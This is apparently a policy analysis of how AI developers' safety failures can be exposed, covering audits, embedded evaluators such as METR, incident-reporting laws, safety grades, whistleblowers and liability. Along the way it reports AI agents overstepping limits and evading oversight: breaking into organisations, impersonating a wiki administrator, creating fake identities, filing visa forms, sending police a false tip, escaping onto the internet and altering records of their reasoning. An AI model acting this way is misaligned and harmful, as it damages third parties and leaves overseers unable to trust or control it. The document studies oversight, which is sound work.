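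A safe harbour would protect specified kinds of cooperation from antitrust suits. Congress created a temporary one for cybersecurity in 2015 so that companies could exchange information about attacks and defences, but it lapsed for six weeks in the autumn of 2025. A 2004 law gives weaker protection to organisations that set technical standards by limiting the damages they might have to pay. To qualify, an organisation must be open to interested parties and balance their interests. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning might not qualify if the three companies kept control of it.

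Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. This is quicker than waiting for Congress, but a favourable reply does not stop private lawsuits. OpenAI's Chris Lehane wants safety talks to go ahead without an exemption, so he evidently thinks the companies can do a lot under existing law.

A safe harbour that is too wide could protect companies that agree on a low level of testing and present it as a safety standard, in an agreement like the German carmakers' on AdBlue tanks. To avoid this, the protection could cover information about dangers, shared tests and minimum standards, while leaving every company free to test more than the others. It could also exclude any agreement that stops a member from publicly criticising another.

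## Remedies that do not rely on rivals speaking out

Rivals may be poorly placed to monitor AI developers, even when they are free to speak. A competitor can test a developer's products and read what it publishes, but it can't see how the developer uses its models internally. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September 2026 that developers often run models internally with key safeguards off, so their published tests may not reflect actual use. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Claude was running without the monitoring Anthropic uses on public versions when it broke into three organisations. A rival testing the public version would have learned little about that risk.

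If rivals can't see the problem, a government would do better to get the facts from people who can, such as auditors, employees and victims.

### How failures came to light in 2026

Hugging Face could disclose the attack on its systems without OpenAI's cooperation, because it could see the damage for itself.

Other failures were harder to spot. OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving tasks together. From 26 May, some of them posted under an administrator's name with one letter swapped for a near-identical Cyrillic one. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that the public heard about this only in September, although OpenAI seems to have known for months. Moody also describes agents that created fake human identities during tests at the UK's AI Security Institute. In that case the institute, a government body, published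 the report.

In October, Anthropic revealed that one of its research agents had started filling in US visa applications and had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The forms were incomplete and the police system treated the tip as spam, so neither did much harm. Kahn (2026) reports in *Strict liability is gaining traction* that Anthropic told the governments months after the events, apparently because it had only just found the incidents in its logs. A duty to report known incidents would not have helped until somebody read those logs.

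### What replaced peer review among auditors

The United States used to rely on audit firms to review each other, and no large firm ever failed another. In 2002, after Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the firms instead. The board inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and it can fine them or ban them from auditing public companies. A compulsory fee on those companies pays for most of its work, so an audit firm can't choose a more lenient inspector.

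The Act also bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit. In 2000, before it passed, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work there. The partner in charge of an audit must now hand over the account after five years, and a committee of outside directors hires the auditor, though the company still pays the fees.

The inspections seem to have helped. In a 2016 study of foreign companies listed in the United States, Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors in countries that admitted the board's inspectors with those in countries that refused. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. Countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways, but those differences are unlikely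 to explain all three results.

Many audits are still poor. In 2024 inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinion in 39% of the audits examined, and in 20% of those by the four largest firms. Inspectors choose risky audits, so the figures for all audits are probably lower. Firms have also tried to cheat the inspectors. KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, partly by hiring a member of the board's staff, and revised paperwork in advance. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

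### Audits of AI developers

Illinois will be the first American state to require independent audits of AI developers. Under a law signed in July 2026, developers of the most advanced models must have an annual audit from January 2028 if their revenue exceeds $500 million a year. Neither California nor New York requires anything similar, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

Under the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state senate passed, the developer chooses and pays the auditor but cannot make payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a copy, with redactions to protect trade secrets and security.

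The auditor must mainly check whether the developer has complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks, which includes following its own published framework. The auditor does not have to judge whether the models are safe, so a developer with a vague framework should find it easier to pass than one that has promised specific tests. The audit would still help detect broken promises, a safety failure that rivals have seldom raised in public.

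The audit section has no equivalent of the accounting board, no limit on consulting and no rule that auditors must rotate. The definitions do not cover "financial interest" either. That could matter for a firm like Accenture, which may do careful work but has a commercial tie to Anthropic, a company it evaluates. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names Accenture as one of the company's evaluators. In December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude and sell services based on it.

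An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that auditors report more accurately when the firms they audit don't choose or pay them. Factories there hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this for a random half of 473 factories. The regulator assigned the auditors, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and engineers rechecked some readings. The researchers reported in 2013 that these auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and that the factories cut their pollution.

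The experiment changed several things at once, so payment alone may not explain the result. Measuring smoke is also much simpler than assessing an AI model. But Illinois could copy the arrangement fairly easily. The senate's version already made large developers pay the state a fee when they file a disclosure statement, and a similar fee could fund auditors that the state assigns.

| | US company accounts since 2002 | Illinois AI audits from 2028 | METR at Anthropic in 2026 |
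|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Outside directors | The developer | Anthropic |
| Payment | From the company | From the developer, whatever the result | No fee, but free use of models |
| Who inspects the auditor | A public board | Nobody specified | Nobody |
| What the public sees | An opinion on the accounts | A redacted report | A redacted report |

Some researchers think it is too early to audit AI safety. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that developers do not make standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a model that does well on a safety test may just have learned to pass it. These are good reasons not to treat an audit as proof that a model is safe, but an auditor could still establish that a developer skipped a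 test it had promised to run.

### An evaluator inside Anthropic

METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face breach, also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was rough, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

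The team could also compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how, in the private version of the same report, the company put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement may have been true, but it could easily have misled readers. No rival could have pointed this out without seeing the private report.

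The difference also mattered for Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR's agreement let it disclose that redactions had affected its findings, so its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. This right is valuable because it at least lets readers know that something is missing.

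Redaction had been a smaller problem in the spring. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted. The November study examined how AI speeds up research, and evidence of danger in that area is also useful to competitors. If AI does more of that research, developers may want to redact more. They have some reason to worry about secrets, since METR itself disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models.

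*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR's staff have social ties to developers' employees and share a building with some of them, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

METR's funding is a smaller problem than its dependence on AI firms for access. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also given METR access and free use of models. An evaluator with enough donor money could buy computing elsewhere, but only Anthropic can let it see Anthropic's private records.

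METR has nonetheless criticised its host. In May METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small, vaguely worded staff survey. Anthropic gave METR deeper access later that year, so the criticism evidently did not end the relationship. By October six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A less accommodating developer could react differently, and a law giving evaluators a right of access would protect METR better than Anthropic's goodwill.

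So far, developers have only made promises about outside evaluation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that every frontier developer should admit embedded evaluators, comparing them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Companies that signed a White House accord also pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. However, developers can ask evaluators to leave, which banks cannot do with their supervisors.

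### What firms must report

Legislators have also begun to require reports of serious incidents. The American laws share much of their wording (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), but their reporting deadlines differ.

| Law | Deadline for reporting | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | $1m per violation | In force since January 2026 |
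| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1m, then $3m for later violations | In force from January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 72 hours after having good reason to believe an incident has occurred | $1m, then $3m for later violations | In force from January 2027, with some duties later |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | The higher of €15m and 3% of worldwide turnover | Fines possible since August 2026 |

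California and Illinois also allow only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines an incident narrowly. It covers stolen model files or loss of control if someone dies or is hurt, and disasters that involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially raises the risk of such a disaster. The Hugging Face breach did not meet this definition, and the false police tip would hardly have met it either.

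Even a report that meets the definition may stay secret. California and Illinois exempt incident reports from their public records laws and publish only anonymous summaries.

The American penalties are also tiny for companies of this size. Suppose that admitting a failure would cost a developer $100 million in lost sales, and that a hidden failure has a 30% chance of coming out anyway. With a $1 million fine, hiding it costs an average of 0.3 × $101 million, or about $30 million, which is less than the cost of admitting it. The developer would report the failure only if the fine were above about $233 million. The EU's maximum fine could change that decision, unlike the American ones, because three per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 is about $1 billion. If better detection raised the chance of discovery to 90%, a fine of about $11 million would be enough.

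The US laws require developers to report incidents involving only their own models. A cloud host or rival that learns of another firm's incident may use the channel that California and Illinois provide for members of the public, as neither law appears to exclude companies from it. But officials must review reports from developers and only "may" review those from the public. Neither law's reporting section protects a company if a partner ends a contract in retaliation.

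European law offers more remedies. A company that builds a product on someone else's general-purpose model can file a formal complaint that the model's provider has broken the AI Act. Microsoft, for example, could file one about the OpenAI models in Copilot. The Act also applies a 2019 whistleblower directive, which protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including suppliers' staff. The directive also protects the companies they work for, and it forbids reprisals such as cancelling a contract for goods or services. If an Amazon engineer reported a breach at Anthropic, the directive could in principle protect Amazon's contract with Anthropic as well as the engineer, but Amazon would still bear any loss on its Anthropic shares.

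In October, after the news about the visa forms and the police tip, the White House went further than American statutes. It ordered frontier developers to immediately disclose any incidents they knew of in which agents had acted without permission, and to help those affected. Kahn describes this as the closest the administration had come to imposing a requirement on AI developers. The order covers smaller incidents than the state laws do, but it still depends on companies looking for them.

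### Grades based on public evidence

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes school-style grades for AI companies. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), released in July, seven experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators, such as whether they test for dangerous capabilities and protect whistleblowers.

| Company | Grade | Score out of 4.3 |
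|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

Grades like these help the public tell companies apart, which should weaken the shared reputation that makes firms keep quiet about each other. Companies are also marked down for missing documents, so they can't avoid a bad grade by publishing nothing. xAI's failure to publish a system card for Grok 4 would probably have shown up in the index even if no rival had complained.

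The institute's review can't catch what a company keeps private. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026 and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. By then OpenAI's agents had escaped onto the internet, according to the timeline by Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. All three campaign against advanced AI, but Moody's account of the wiki also puts the agents there in May. The reviewers were working from public documents and a survey that only five of the nine companies answered, and OpenAI had not told the public about the escape, so they weren't careless to miss it.

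Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several panel members are well-known critics of the industry. Mistral complained that the method penalises companies whose models anyone can download and adapt. Readers can check such objections against the published evidence, but the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential.

The November 2026 statement that called Anthropic unsafe also relied on public information. It criticised Anthropic for dropping its promise to pause unilaterally, for which the index had already marked the company down in July. The signatures publicised the charge but did not reveal a hidden failure.

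### Employees and outside researchers

An employee can reveal a failure when everyone with a financial interest wants it kept quiet. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds from 1996 to 2004 at large American companies, and reported in 2010 that employees had exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission. In health care, where employees can often claim part of the money the government recovers, they exposed 41%, so a reward seems to make a large difference. The study could only count frauds that came out, so nobody knows what share of all frauds employees reveal.

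California and Illinois protect whistleblowers but do not reward them. California bars developers from punishing employees who tell state or federal authorities about a serious danger or a breach of the law, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes similar protection in Illinois. But both laws cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents. An accountant who found evidence of an accident in a supplier's invoice might not qualify, and an engineer at a partner company would not. Neither law specifically protects someone who goes to a newspaper.

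A company can also have a whistleblowing policy and still press staff to keep quiet. The safety index gave Meta reasonable marks for its whistleblowing policy but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Staff who own shares have another reason to hesitate, because exposing a failure could reduce their wealth. A reward paid from the fine would offset some of that loss, but only a little if the fine were $1 million.

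Developers' terms of service often forbid attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, so outside researchers may lose their accounts or be sued for reporting a flaw. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise not to punish good-faith research. The following year they proposed a standard form for reporting flaws and a centre that would pass each report to every affected developer, since a trick that defeats one model often works on others.

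Researchers who look for security flaws in software already have some legal protection. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop companies from suing, and it may not cover testing AI models for dangerous advice or deception. A law could protect researchers who report an AI flaw privately and wait a fixed time before publishing, as Google's Project Zero does with software flaws. But researchers could still test only the models they have access to, so they would have missed most of what went wrong inside OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

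### Making developers pay for harm

Damage to its reputation hurts a company only if customers hear about a failure and care enough to leave. Liability could replace some of that pressure, because a single victim can sue even if every customer stays. Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove that the developer was careless. Kahn compares this to the rule in many places that someone who keeps a tiger is liable for any injuries it causes, whatever precautions the owner took.

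Lawsuits can also force out information that a company and its partners have kept quiet. Brooke Melton died in 2010 after the ignition switch in a Chevrolet Cobalt slipped out of position. An engineer working for her family's lawyer took several switches apart and discovered that the part had changed without getting a new part number. The supplier, Delphi, had made both versions, but neither it nor General Motors had warned drivers. General Motors began to recall the cars in February 2014, and its compensation fund eventually accepted 124 death claims. However, the case took years, and the family's first settlement was confidential.

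Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability deters poorly when the firm responsible could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. Both could happen in AI. A very large disaster might cost more than a developer is worth. A victim of a cyberattack might never learn which model was used, particularly if only the developer has the logs. Kahn also warns that strict liability could discourage open-source development and push AI companies to compete with their own customers. A developer that pays for harm its customers cause may prefer to sell the finished service itself.

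Strict liability might make developers more careful, but it might also discourage their investors from publicizing safety failures. If Google published evidence that Claude was unsafe, victims could use it in court, and Google's stake in Anthropic might lose more value than it would without strict liability. Google would also have a stronger reason to press Anthropic privately to prevent accidents.

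### If the firm and its partners stay silent

None of these remedies would reveal every kind of failure if the developer and all its partners said nothing.

| Remedy | Failure it could reveal despite their silence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Annual audit | A broken promise or skipped test | May come up to a year late |
| Embedded evaluator | An incident recorded in internal logs | The developer controls access and redactions |
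| Incident-reporting law | Little, unless an outsider reports it | Relies mainly on the firm responsible |
| Public grades | Missing documents | Internal failures stay hidden |
| Protected employee | Anything that staff notice | The employee risks their career |
| Protected researcher | A flaw in a public model | No view of internal models |
| Liability | Harm to an identifiable victim | Comes after the damage, often years later |

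The wiki is a useful test because OpenAI seems to have known about it and said nothing for months. A protected employee or an embedded evaluator with access to the logs would have had a good chance of finding it. The safety index did not detect it, and an annual audit might not have begun until the following year. Anthropic itself had missed the visa forms, so its employees could not have reported them. An evaluator searching the logs seems the most likely to have found them.

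Several weak methods can together expose most failures. Suppose an evaluator has a 40% chance of finding a hidden failure, an employee has a 20% chance of reporting it, and an outside researcher or victim has a 25% chance of noticing it. If these chances are independent, the failure has a 36% chance of staying hidden (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.75) and a 64% chance of being exposed.

The evaluator and the employee may not be independent of each other, because both rely on the same logs. Chan's colleague Sam Manning said that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had tried to cover their tracks and alter records of their reasoning. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to read those records "super, super unreliable". In October METR urged developers to protect their monitoring tools as carefully as their most important security systems, because AI systems had begun to hide evidence of their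 misbehaviour.
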